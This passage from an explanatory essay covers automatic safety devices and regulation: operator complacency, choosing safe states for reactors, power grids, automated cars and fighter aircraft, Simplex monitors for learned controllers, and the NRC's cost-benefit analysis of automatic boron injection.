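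With the original trigger setting at the chemical plant, the device trips correctly in about one batch in 10,000 and spuriously in about ten, so only about one trip in eleven is real. Even so, cancelling a trip without further evidence saves about $0.9 million but carries a 9 percent chance of a $100 million accident, an average loss of $9 million. The power to cancel is useful only if the operator has information that the device lacks and enough time to use it.

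### Complacency

All of these calculations assume that installing the device doesn't change how the operator behaves. Parasuraman's 1996 experiments suggest that it does, because people noticed fewer engine malfunctions when automation did the monitoring.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on two problems in how people use automated systems. *Complacency* is poor monitoring of the system, and it appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. *Automation bias* is following a decision aid's wrong advice, or failing to act because the aid gave no prompt. It affected teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions did not prevent it. Parasuraman and Manzey explain both problems largely by how people divide their attention.

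Some of this inattention may be reasonable. If one batch in 10,000 becomes dangerous and the device misses 1 percent of those, the operator has to rescue the plant once in a million batches. The operator's time might do more good on other work. The reason for the inattention makes little difference to the regulator, because an operator who sensibly stops watching still provides no backup.

The experiments also conflict. In Ephrath and Curry's simulator study, pilots missed failures only on the axis they were flying by hand. Jamieson and Skraaning, who have studied complex process control in realistic simulators for twenty years, found human-factors models of little use in predicting performance. They were replying to another researcher, Kaber, not to Parasuraman and Manzey, but their experience is a reason not to apply laboratory error rates directly to a control room. The research is good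 evidence that people can come to rely on automation, but a weak basis for predicting how much a particular crew will.

The effect on safety depends on what the operator neglects. If reliance triples the operator's miss rate to 0.9, both protections together miss 0.009 of demands, still far below the operator's original 0.3. But operators who expect the device to catch any mistake might also control the pressure less carefully, which would make dangerous batches more common. If they became about 21 times as frequent, the expected loss with the device would equal the original loss without it. A regulator can watch for such an increase by requiring the plant to record every demand on the device as well as every accident.

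### The cases left to people

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argues that automation can increase the problems people have in running a plant. A designer who regards operators as unreliable tries to remove them, but still leaves them the tasks the designer cannot work out how to automate. In many plants those tasks include dealing with abnormal conditions. An operator's record on ordinary faults may therefore be a poor guide to how well the operator will handle the few that the device misses.

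Bainbridge gives several reasons why operators become worse at these tasks. Physical skills decay without use, so an experienced operator who has only monitored for years may overcorrect and set the process oscillating. Operators also need time to work out what the plant is doing. Those who control a plant by hand may come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this, but an operator who takes over in an emergency has to decide with very little information.

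Most people also cannot watch reliably for rare faults. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 lost power in one engine near California, and the autopilot counteracted the resulting roll. Sheridan and Nadler recount that the pilot, busy diagnosing the engine, missed the few signs of this correction. The aircraft dropped before he switched to manual control and recovered at 9,500 feet. In 1994 the autopilot of an ATR-72 near Chicago compensated for ice on the wings until it reached its limit and disengaged.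 The aircraft rolled sharply, and the surprised crew could not regain control.

These accidents support Bainbridge's argument, but they involve automation that flew the aircraft continuously. A device that only closes a valve in an emergency leaves operators running the plant from day to day, so they keep more of their skill and their knowledge of the plant's condition, though they may still get little practice at emergencies. Bainbridge also draws on earlier studies and practical experience but does not estimate how often automation makes things worse, so a regulator has to check for this risk in each case.

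Bainbridge suggests that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator, and that designers make automatic systems fail in obvious ways. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators rarely have to step in.

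Bainbridge still considers a reliable automatic response necessary for failures that develop within a few seconds, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks they should not build the process. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, she recommends making it automatic. An aircraft in flight cannot simply shut down, so a person or a device has to stabilise it.

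## Choosing between stopping, slowing down and switching to a backup

An automatic device required by a regulator should bring the system to a safe state. For many machines, such as conveyor belts, that means switching them off. Switching off may not be safe for systems that stay hot or keep moving afterwards, or that supply something people cannot do without for long.

A designer can test a proposed safe state by assuming that the device has worked perfectly and that nobody touches the system afterwards, then asking what would go wrong after a minute, a day or a month. Switching off a cold store's power after an electrical fault protects it from fire, but the food starts to spoil within hours. The designer then has to add what is missing, such as a second cooling unit, or look for a less drastic action.

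### Shutting down a reactor

When a nuclear reactor shuts down automatically, control rods move into the core, absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction within seconds. The fuel still produces heat because the products of earlier fission continue to decay. A common approximation, named after the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner, gives this *decay heat* P as a share of the reactor's previous power P₀:

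P/P₀ = 0.066 × (t⁻⁰·² − (t + T)⁻⁰·²)

In the formula, t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor ran before shutdown, both in seconds. The table applies the formula to a reactor that produced 3,000 megawatts (MW) of heat for a year. The last column assumes the water is already at its boiling point at atmospheric pressure.

| Time since shutdown | Share of previous power | Heat | Water boiled away per hour |
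|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 4.0% | 119 MW | 190 tonnes |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 32 MW | 51 tonnes |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 14 MW | 22 tonnes |
| 30 days | 0.1% | 4 MW | 7 tonnes |

Shutting down a nuclear reactor cuts its heat output by about 96 percent within ten seconds, but the remaining heat can boil away the water that covers the fuel, and the fuel then overheats and melts. The plant must therefore keep cooling the fuel for weeks after a shutdown. In 2011 the three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shut down automatically when an earthquake struck. The tsunami that followed knocked out most of the plant's power, cooling failed, and all three cores melted. The shutdown system had worked, so checking it alone would not have revealed the failure.

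Cooling the reactor is often less urgent than stopping the chain reaction. The chain reaction may have to stop within seconds, but operators may have minutes or hours to start some cooling systems because water already in the reactor absorbs heat for a while. A regulator has to work out the time available for each task separately, and may reasonably require an automatic device to stop the reaction but let an operator start those cooling systems.

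### Disconnecting part of a power grid

Shutting down a power grid would cut off everyone, so its automatic protection disconnects some customers to keep the rest supplied. If a large power station fails, demand exceeds generation. The remaining generators slow down as some of their rotational energy helps meet the excess demand, and the grid's frequency falls. If it falls too far, more generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse.

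*Under-frequency load shedding* interrupts this sequence. Relays disconnect blocks of customers as the frequency falls past a series of set points. The North American standard, NERC's *PRC-006-5*, requires grid planners to design a programme that can handle a shortfall of up to 25 percent of demand. In simulations, the frequency must stay above a specified curve for 60 seconds or until it settles between 59.3 and 60.7 hertz (Hz), close to the normal 60. SERC, the reliability organisation for the south-eastern United States, also requires set points to be 0.2 to 0.5 Hz apart and no lower than 58.4 Hz. It requires each relay to wait at least six cycles, or a tenth of a second, which helps to prevent a momentary dip from disconnecting customers.

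The frequency initially falls at f₀ΔP/(2H) hertz per second, where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the missing share of generation, and H is the energy stored in the spinning machines, measured in seconds of full output. Suppose a 60 Hz grid loses 20 percent of its generation and H is 4 seconds. The frequency falls by 1.5 Hz a second and reaches 59.3 Hz in about half a second. A first block of customers, 10 percent of demand, is disconnected a tenth of a second later, which halves the rate of fall. A second block of the same size is disconnected after the frequency passes 59.0 Hz. The fall then stops at about 58.9 Hz, less than a second after the loss and sooner than any control-room operator could have disconnected the customers. The remaining generators then have to bring the frequency back up.

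Load shedding activated during the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 but could not prevent the collapse. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from an investigation organised by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes this failure to the blackout's cause, overvoltage, which had never before caused a blackout in Europe. Some generators hold voltage down by absorbing *reactive power*, which flows back and forth in the grid without delivering energy. When such a generator disconnects, the voltage rises, which can cause others to disconnect.

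The Spanish grid collapsed in less than half a minute on 28 April 2025, according to *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the grid operator Red Eléctrica's own account. At 12:32:57 a transformer in Granada tripped and cut off 355 MW of generation. Nineteen seconds later the grid lost 727 MW in Badajoz, and then another 928 MW across several provinces. By 12:33:24 it had collapsed. As the frequency fell, load shedding disconnected pumps at hydroelectric plants at 49.5 and 49.3 Hz (the normal frequency in Europe is 50 Hz), and other customers from 49 Hz. But disconnecting customers also raises the voltage, which made the original problem of high voltage worse. This probably didn't change the outcome, since Red Eléctrica considered the grid beyond saving once it had lost so much generation.

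Each generator that disconnected put its own equipment in a safe state but put the grid at greater risk. Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, called several of these disconnections inappropriate because the voltage at the connection to its network was still within limits. Red Eléctrica has an interest in blaming the generators, but ENTSO-E also found that many protection settings departed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. A regulator who approves each plant's safe state separately can miss a hazard that arises when many plants enter their safe states together.

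The grid did have *shunt reactors*, which lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, but Spanish operators switched them by hand. About 58 percent of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which two Spanish power companies paid for, recommends automatic switching and reports that the French grid operator uses it for about half of its comparable equipment. In Sweden in 2022, 35 devices switched automatically during a seven-second fault and helped prevent a collapse. Part of Spain's problem therefore seems to have been that it had automated the wrong action for this hazard.

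A fallback can also stay active after the problem it was meant to solve has passed. Earlier that day, operators had set a direct-current link with France to constant power, which helped damp oscillations in the grid. The link stayed in that mode and kept exporting 1,000 MW to France while Spain and Portugal ran short of power. The alternating-current lines to France did disconnect, which kept the collapse from spreading.

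Even for an ordinary fall in frequency, a load-shedding programme needs regular checks. EPRI reports that in major events around the world over the past five years, such schemes have disconnected less demand than expected, partly because of small local generators. A district with many solar panels may draw little from the grid at noon, so disconnecting it helps little.

### Bringing an automated car to a stop

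An automated car can stop, but where and how quickly it stops affects other people on the road. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on motorway-type roads while the person in the driving seat does something else. When the system can no longer continue, such as when the motorway is about to end, it issues a *transition demand*, a request that the driver take over. The regulation requires the car to then immediately suspend whatever the driver was doing on its built-in displays.

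If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a *minimal-risk manoeuvre*. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the transition demand before starting, except after a severe fault, and it normally brakes no harder than 4 metres per second squared. If a collision is imminent at any point, the car performs an emergency manoeuvre without waiting for the driver.

Amendments listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h. At that speed, the car travels 361 metres during the 10-second wait and another 163 while braking, so it has to keep driving safely for about 19 seconds after requesting help. A sensor failure that prevented this would leave the car without a usable fallback. The car must still be able to steer and brake after the fault that ends normal operation, just as a reactor must still be cooled.

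Ten seconds is too short for some drivers because response times vary widely. This is tolerable because the manoeuvre still protects drivers who respond late or not at all. The manoeuvre gives less protection when a driver takes the wheel quickly without understanding the situation, because taking over ends the automatic response.

A car stopped in a motorway lane is also only partly safe, because another vehicle may hit it from behind. Stopping on the hard shoulder is usually safer, but the car has to cross other lanes to get there, which takes longer and places greater demands on its sensors. The 2022 amendments added provisions on lane changes and minimal-risk manoeuvres.

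A car with nobody in the driving seat has to carry out the whole fallback itself. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The rules rely on a *safety case*, a documented argument by the manufacturer that the system is safe enough. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), one of the two new instruments requires simulations, track tests and road tests, and continued monitoring after the cars enter service. GlobalAutoRegs also notes that negotiators were still amending the fallback requirements of the other, Regulation No. 185, in the month it was adopted. A safety case suits driverless fallback because the best place to stop depends on the road, but it gives an inspector more to judge than a fixed 10-second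 rule does.

### Taking control of an aircraft for a few seconds

A fighter aircraft cannot pull over and stop as a car can. Its safe state is level or climbing flight away from the ground, which only a pilot or a device can maintain. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 percent of pilot deaths in the F-16 fighter to crashes in which the pilot unknowingly flies a working aircraft into the ground. Engineers first tried warnings, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that six different warning systems did not change the F-16's accident rate. Warnings could not help an unconscious pilot, and they often came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off.

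The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flies the recovery itself. It locates the aircraft by satellite navigation and compares its predicted path with a digital terrain map. Recovery begins "at the last instant", according to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory. The system rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and then returns control to the pilot.

Waiting reduces unnecessary activations, as an invented example shows. An aircraft dives at 30 degrees and 200 metres a second, so it loses 100 metres of height each second. Pulling up at five times the force of gravity takes about 140 metres of height, and rolling level first takes a second, which uses another 100 metres. An automatic recovery can therefore wait until the aircraft is 240 metres above the ground. A warning has to allow perhaps three more seconds for the pilot to react, so it has to sound at 540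 metres. Pilots often dive on purpose at that height, intending to pull up themselves.

Air Combat Command, which prepares the US Air Force's fighter units, lists as a design requirement that the system activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. According to DefenceTalk, engineers further reduced unwanted activations by adjusting the predicted paths, recovery manoeuvres and height margins. These changes also widened the protection, and moving the trigger alone could not have achieved both.

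AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes one of them, a trainee who had lost consciousness under high acceleration. These cases are good evidence that the system can save pilots whom no warning would have reached. But both counts come from the system's developers and cover only successes, so they do not show how often it failed to act when needed or acted when it was not needed. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of ground collisions. The automatic recovery also depends on the satellite position and the terrain map, and an error in either could make it start too late.

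### The Simplex architecture

Auto GCAS resembles a more general design, the *Simplex architecture*, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a complex controller that performs well but has no safety guarantee, a simple backup controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers originally used the design to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment. They could verify the simple controller thoroughly even when they couldn't analyze the complex one.

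*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a backup only has to maintain or recover safety, not do the main system's job. For example, a delivery robot's backup doesn't need to be able to deliver anything, as long as it can stop the robot.

The monitor has to switch while the backup can still succeed. Engineers call the set of conditions from which it can do so the *recoverable region*. Suppose a robot moves towards a wall at speed v, the backup brakes at a rate b, and the monitor checks the distance every τ seconds. Between checks, the complex controller might accelerate at a rate of up to a. The monitor can safely leave it in charge until the next check only if the distance to the wall is greater than

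vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/(2b)

The first two terms are the distance the robot may cover before the next check, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. At 4 metres a second, with checks every half second, a possible acceleration of 1 metre per second squared and braking at 2, the robot needs about 7.2 metres. If it braked immediately, it would need only 4 metres, so a designer who forgot the delay would set the boundary much too close.

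A better backup does not make up for a boundary that triggers it too late. If an engineer improves the brakes to 3 metres per second squared, the required distance falls to 5.5 metres, so a robot with a boundary at 5 metres can still hit the wall at 1.7 metres a second. The old brakes would stop it in time if the boundary were at 7.5 metres. The improved backup might score better in every average test of braking, but with the 5-metre boundary it takes over too late to guarantee a stop. Spain's shunt reactors had the same weakness, since operators would have had to start connecting the rest of them before the voltage looked dangerous.

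Moving the boundary outward causes more spurious trips, but calculating the recoverable region more exactly can reduce them. Engineers may calculate the boundary in advance, which saves computing time, or predict the system's possible paths while it runs. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies the description of the recoverable region as the main constraint on safe switching. The monitor also needs a rule for when to hand control back. If it does so as soon as the system is back inside the boundary, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, so designers often require some extra margin first.

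Several recent papers use machine-learning systems as the complex controller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* examines two systems that use deep learning and finds that each needs its own switching rule. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) focuses on perception, the step in which a vehicle works out what is around it. A monitor with a wrong estimate of the distance to an obstacle can switch too late even if its formula is correct. In the paper's design, the learned and verified parts therefore work together to perceive obstacles. An earlier design, Neural Simplex, passed only limited information between the controllers to avoid unnecessary fallbacks.

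*GURU* applies the pattern to a hierarchy of learned agents for engineering and operations. A rules engine decides when to replace an agent's output with that of a validated program, such as a collision-avoidance algorithm. The paper also describes using different designs as the established defence against common-cause failures in software. These papers show how engineers can build the switch around a learned system, but they are weak evidence of how often the switch would fail over years of service. The guarantee holds only where engineers can define the recoverable region and measure whether the system is still inside it. That is fairly easy for a robot near a wall, and much harder for software whose harmful effects have no obvious measure like distance or speed.

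### A rule for choosing the action

A designer can compare stopping, slowing down and switching to a backup by asking how long the system can stay in the resulting state, who is harmed when it enters that state, and how normal operation resumes.

| State | How long it lasts | Who bears the harm | How operation resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor shut down | As long as cooling continues | Electricity customers and the owner | Operators find the cause and restart |
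| Some grid customers disconnected | Until the remaining generation fails or recovers | The disconnected customers | Operators reconnect them in blocks |
| Car stopped in its lane | Until another vehicle comes too close | Occupants and other road users | A driver or recovery crew moves it |
| Aircraft climbing away | Seconds, unless someone keeps flying it | The pilot, if it interrupts a mission | The pilot takes over |

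The holding time has to be longer than the time needed to restore operation or reach a more lasting state. After the Iberian blackout, restoring supply took about 12 hours in Portugal and almost 16 in Spain, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* (2026). A hospital with generator fuel for 8 hours would have run out in either country. If the holding time is too short, the regulator can require a way to extend it, such as more fuel or a second source of cooling, along with the automatic action.

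The second question matters because an owner may choose a state that protects its own equipment but harms others, as the Spanish generators did. Similarly, a trading halt protects some investors but prevents others from selling.

The rule should also specify who may restart the system after a fallback or shutdown and what they have to check first. If a grid operator reconnects every customer at once, the frequency may fall again, and if a machine restarts by itself before anyone has found the fault, it may repeat the accident. The same requirement applies to staged responses for AI agents.

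The regulator should prefer the action that does the least total harm, among those that finish within the time available and lead to a state that lasts long enough. That often means slowing down or disconnecting a part first, then stopping completely if that fails. The first stage has to start early enough to leave time for the second. If a chemical plant has 60 seconds and a full shutdown takes 45, the plant can try a reduced flow for at most 15 seconds. If engineers need 20 seconds to tell whether the reduction has worked, the device should shut the plant down at once.

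## Weighing costs and benefits: automatic shutdown in nuclear reactors

Once a regulator has chosen what an automatic device should do, it has to decide whether the device is worth its cost. In 1983 the staff of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, weighed the costs and benefits of a backup shutdown system in boiling-water reactors. They showed their calculations, and the agency later checked how accurate the forecasts had been.

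### The calculation

The benefit of a mandate is the harm it prevents beyond what would happen without it. If a device lowers the yearly probability of an accident from p₀ to p₁, the accident does harm worth H, and the plant will run for T more years, the benefit is

(p₀ − p₁) × H × T

The starting probability p₀ should describe the plant as it would be without the mandate, including any improvements the owner would make anyway. Otherwise the device's estimated benefit will include the effect of those improvements. A regulator considering several devices should also add them one at a time and compare the extra benefit of each with its extra cost, because an expensive device can look worthwhile when it is assessed together with a cheap one that provides most of the benefit.

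The costs include equipment, maintenance, downtime during installation, and spurious trips. In the early 1980s, American utilities estimated that replacing an idle reactor's electricity cost $500,000 a day, and that equipment made up only about 30 percent of the cost of the changes the NRC was considering.

To price a nuclear accident, the NRC starts with the sum of the radiation doses that members of the public receive, measured in *person-rem*. In 2022 it adopted a value of $5,200 per person-rem in 2014 prices. This is $9 million for each death prevented, multiplied by the roughly 5.8 in 10,000 chance that one person-rem causes a fatal cancer.

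### The American and British tests

The NRC calls a new requirement for an existing plant a *backfit*. In 1985, it added a cost test to its backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109. The agency must show that a backfit would substantially increase safety and that this increase justifies the cost. The test does not apply to changes needed for adequate protection of the public, which the NRC can require regardless of cost.

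British law requires the owner to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a mine, courts have taken this to mean that an owner may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A measure is therefore compulsory even if it costs somewhat more than it is worth.

The law sets no number for gross disproportion. At the inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor in the 1980s, Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that the cost could be up to twice the benefit for low risks to the public and up to ten times for high ones. British regulators base the value of preventing a death on the government's figure for road accidents, which is now more than £2 million, and the Health and Safety Executive has doubled it for deaths from cancer. If that is doubled again for disproportion, an owner might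 have to spend about £8 million to prevent one cancer death. This is fairly close to the American figure, although the British start from a much lower value of life.

### When the control rods fail to move

Several times a year, a disturbance such as a loss of cooling-water supply requires a reactor to shut down. If the control rods then fail to enter the core, the chain reaction continues. Engineers call a rapid shutdown a scram, and they call this failure an *anticipated transient without scram* (ATWS).

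Boiling-water reactors have a backup shutdown system, the *standby liquid control system*, which pumps a neutron-absorbing boron solution into the reactor. In most plants an operator had to start it by hand. Owners were reluctant to automate it because a spurious injection would shut the reactor down for days while workers cleaned the boron out of the water.

*Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram (ATWS)* (Minogue, 1983) set out the staff's calculation for the agency's commissioners. The staff assumed that 4.3 serious disturbances would occur each year and that the control rods would fail on 3 in 100,000 demands. That gives about 129 failed shutdowns per million years of operation.

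In 30 percent of these cases, valves would cut the reactor off from its condenser, which normally turns its steam back into water. All the steam would then go into a large pool inside the plant. The staff counted a case as an accident if the pool passed 200°F (93°C), because the steam might then damage the structure that contains the radioactive material. The existing boron pumps were too slow to prevent this, so the staff counted all 39 of these cases per million years as accidents. In the other 70 percent, the operators would have about 17 minutes to act, and the staff's assumptions imply that the operators would fail about 15 percent of the time. This added 14 accidents per million years, for a total of 53.

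The staff then considered two cheaper changes. One was a separate automatic system for inserting the control rods, which would remove the electrical failures, about two-thirds of the total. The other was to double the flow of boron solution to the equivalent of 86 gallons a minute. With the faster flow, operators could prevent an accident even when the reactor was cut off from its condenser, but only if they acted within about two minutes. The staff assumed that half would not act in time and that some of the rest would make mistakes later.

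| Arrangement | Cut off from condenser | Condenser available | Total accidents per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing plant | 39 | 14 | 53 |
| Second rod system and faster boron flow | 7.5 | 4.5 | 12 |
| Automatic boron injection as well | | | 2.6 |

For the last row, the staff assumed that the automatic injection would fail on 1 percent of demands and that operators would fail to establish long-term cooling on 5 percent. Together, these failures would affect about 6 percent of the 43 failed shutdowns per million years that would remain after the second rod system was in place. Operators would therefore account for about five-sixths of the remaining risk, even with automatic injection.

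### The price of automating

The staff put the harm from one accident at $10 billion, valuing about 10 million person-rem at $1,000 each, the figure they used at the time. This estimate covered only the effects of radiation on people outside the plant and left out the loss of the reactor itself. The staff multiplied by 30 years of operation and did not discount later years.

The two cheaper changes reduced the yearly probability of an accident by 41 in a million, which was worth $12.3 million per reactor. They cost $3.5 million, so the benefits were about 3.5 times the cost. Automating the boron injection reduced the probability by a further 9.4 in a million, worth $2.8 million. The cost estimate came from the Utility Group on ATWS, which represented 22 electricity companies.

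| Cost of automating an existing reactor | $ million |
|---|---|
| Design, equipment and installation | 3.35 |
| Downtime for installation | 10.0 |
| One spurious injection in 30 years (10 days of downtime) | 5.0 |
| Financing, operation and maintenance | 4.2 |
| **Total** | **22.55** |

At this price, automation provided only 13 cents of benefit per dollar. If the staff had assessed all the changes as one package, they would have found a benefit of $15.1 million for $26 million, or 58 cents per dollar. That combined figure would not have shown that the package contained both a bargain and a very poor investment.

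The same document gives the industry's cost estimate for automation as $23.6 million, about $1 million more than the sum of its items, and doesn't explain the difference. It also values automation at $4.6 million in one passage and at $2.8 million in its tables. The larger value is about right if the comparison starts from a plant that has the second rod system but not the faster boron flow. If so, it includes the benefit of the faster flow, which cost only $200,000 and did not need automation. The $2.8 million is the better figure for automation alone.

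Both values are far below the $22.5 million cost. Once the cheaper changes were in place, removing the entire remaining risk of 12 in a million would have been worth only $3.6 million, so even a perfectly reliable device would not have justified the cost.

The staff's estimate exaggerated the benefit by counting every overheated pool as a release of radiation, although many might not have led to one. The companies that supplied the cost figures mostly opposed any rule, and Ohio Citizens for Responsible Energy, the group that wanted the Perry plant automated, reports that NRC staff had suspected them of overestimating costs in 1978. But the estimated costs would have had to be about eight times too high to change the result.

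### New plants

Builders can install an automatic system in a new reactor before it starts to produce electricity, which avoids the $10 million cost of downtime. The other costs still total about $12.5 million, so each dollar spent would yield 22 cents of benefit.

Minogue's tables nevertheless list the cost for a new plant as only $5 million, which gives 56 cents of benefit per dollar. They group new plants with unfinished ones that already had the automatic equipment. The $5 million equals the estimate for one spurious injection, so it seems to leave out the equipment and its upkeep. That makes some sense for a plant whose owner has already bought the equipment, but the figure is too low for a plant still being designed.

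The staff also described the ratio for new plants as close to 1. The only way to get that ratio from their figures is to divide the doubtful $4.6 million by $5 million.

Using the staff's own $5 million, the American and British approaches give different answers for new plants:

| | Existing reactor | New reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of automation | $2.8 million | $2.8 million |
| Cost | $22.5 million | $5 million |
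| Cost as a multiple of benefit | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| Worth it if benefit must exceed cost? | No | No |
| Worth it if cost may be twice the benefit? | No | Yes |
| Worth it if cost may be ten times the benefit? | Yes | Yes |

The result also depends on the value assigned to a life. By the NRC's current estimate of cancer risk, an accident that exposed the public to 10 million person-rem would cause about 5,800 deaths. Automating an existing reactor would have prevented 1.6 deaths on average over 30 years, at about $33 million per death in 2014 prices. Automating a new reactor would have cost $5 million, or about $7 million per death prevented in 2014 prices. If a life is valued at the current figure of $9 million, automation would pass a strict cost-benefit test in new reactors but not in existing ones.

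The NRC adopted the staff's approach in June 1984 as 10 CFR 50.62. The rule requires automatic boron injection in boiling-water reactors that received a construction permit after July 1984, and in earlier ones that had already been designed and built with it. At other boiling-water reactors, operators may start the injection manually. The 1981 proposal would have made automation the default, so the final rule was much more lenient towards existing plants.

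The staff gave reasons for the requirement that did not depend on the ratio. They considered boiling-water reactors especially vulnerable because the containment might fail before the core melted, releasing more radiation. They also believed that designers could make spurious injections rare, and most of the planned reactors already had the automatic feature. Finally, the staff wanted to meet their own target of no more than about 10 such accidents per million years. The cheaper changes left boiling-water reactors slightly above that target, at 12, while automation brought them well below it.

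They treated the ratio as an aid to judgement because both the probabilities and the costs were so uncertain. This left room for inconsistent decisions. After the failures at the Salem plant in 1983, the staff also proposed a second shutdown system for Westinghouse reactors, which they expected to return $1.10 for each dollar spent. In December 1984 the NRC decided not to require it, even though another measure that appeared to lose money went ahead.

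### The dispute over Perry

The Perry plant in Ohio fell between the two categories because its owners had a construction permit from before 1984 but had not finished building the plant. The rule applied to such a plant only if it had "already been designed and built to include this feature".

According to Ohio Citizens for Responsible Energy, Perry's owners accepted a General Electric design that included automatic injection in 1981 but later chose manual operation. The owners told the licensing board that the requirement did not apply because they were designing and building the system for manual use. The citizens' group replied that the system could still work automatically and that the owners themselves estimated the cost of automating it at only $100,000. The group argued that letting an owner escape the rule by leaving the last part unbuilt would defeat the rule's purpose.

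The drafting history supports both sides. The staff's summary for the commissioners referred to plants "designed to include this feature". The group also quotes a letter in which Ray, the chairman of the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards, referred to plants with "the capability to automate" and called the proposed rule an appropriate approach. But the literal wording of two other documents favours the owners: the staff's technical report referred to plants that "have installed" an automatic system, and the final rule uses the phrase "designed and built".

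The economics favour the group, though less clearly than its brief suggests. Automation at Perry was worth $2.8 million and would cost $100,000, but that cost excludes spurious injections. If one happened in 30 years, at a cost of $5 million, automation would lose money. Leaving maintenance aside, it would break even at about one spurious injection in 55 years. Whether automation made sense at Perry therefore depended mostly on how often the device would operate by mistake.

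When the group filed its brief in September 1984, the licensing board had asked both sides to explain the history of the rule and had not yet decided the case. Whatever the outcome of such a case, a rule that exempts unfinished equipment gives owners a reason not to finish it.

### How the forecasts turned out

The NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule*, published in 2003, compared the forecasts with experience. It concluded that the rule had reduced the risk at a reasonable cost. The estimated accident rate at boiling-water reactors had fallen to about 1 per million years, below the 12 the staff had expected.

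The largest identifiable cause of the fall in risk was that reactors needed to shut down much less often. Automatic shutdowns fell from about 4 per reactor-year in 1983 to 0.5 from 1997 on. Fewer shutdowns mean fewer occasions when the control rods can fail, so this alone cut the risk by a factor of eight. The 1984 rule did not require fewer shutdowns, but the NRC had recommended them when it issued the rule, and the industry had promised to investigate and correct the cause of every automatic shutdown.

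The costs were also lower than expected. The NRC put the total for the 102 reactors in the comparison at $166 million, against a forecast of $354 million.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Design, installation, operation and maintenance | $142 million | $142 million |
| Electricity lost to spurious trips | $212 million | $24 million |
| **Total** | **$354 million** | **$166 million** |

The whole saving came from spurious trips, which cost about a ninth of what the industry had predicted. The first row is identical in both columns, which suggests that the reviewers reused the old estimate instead of collecting the owners' actual spending. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the industry overestimated the cost of spurious trips, but it doesn't show whether the industry's other estimates were accurate.

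These results don't show that the NRC should have automated existing plants, because even with no spurious injections, a retrofit would have cost about $17.5 million for a benefit of $2.8 million. But fewer spurious trips might have made automation worthwhile at Perry and other plants that could automate cheaply. Most of the new equipment in the comparison was of other kinds, so its good record does not show how often automatic boron injection would have started by mistake.

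The review compares the risk before and after the rule, which favors the rule by counting the benefit of fewer shutdowns as part of its effect. If the industry would have reduced shutdowns anyway, because each one costs money, the accident rate at boiling-water reactors would have fallen from 53 to about 6 per million years without any new equipment. The rule's benefit would then be at most the further fall from 6 to 1, worth about $1.5 million per reactor, less than half the forecast cost of $3.5 million. This assumption is extreme, since the NRC's recommendation probably had some effect, and nobody in 1984 could be sure that shutdowns would become so rare. But it shows how much the result depends on what would have happened without the mandate.

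Fewer shutdowns also weaken the case for further automation. At 0.5 demands a year, automatic boron injection would be worth only about $330,000 over 30 years on the staff's original assumptions. An owner may get more safety for the money by preventing disturbances than by automating the response to them.

All of these estimates depend on how often the control rods fail, which is still uncertain. No reactor covered by the review had suffered a complete failure of its shutdown system since 1984. The NRC added up the failure rates of individual components and estimated that the system in boiling-water reactors failed on about 6 in a million demands. A simpler method, counting one failure in 8,119 demands up to 1995, gives about 120 in a million, or 20 times as many. That failure happened in 1980, and owners had since improved their equipment, so the lower figure may be closer to the truth.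 According to the review, narrowing the range would likely take many more years of operation.

Boiling-water reactors also still relied heavily on their operators. The review estimated that if the control rods failed, the remaining protection would fail in 36 percent of cases, worse than the 23 percent the staff had expected in 1983. Operators at most plants had to start the boron injection and lower the water level at the right time, within as little as two minutes.

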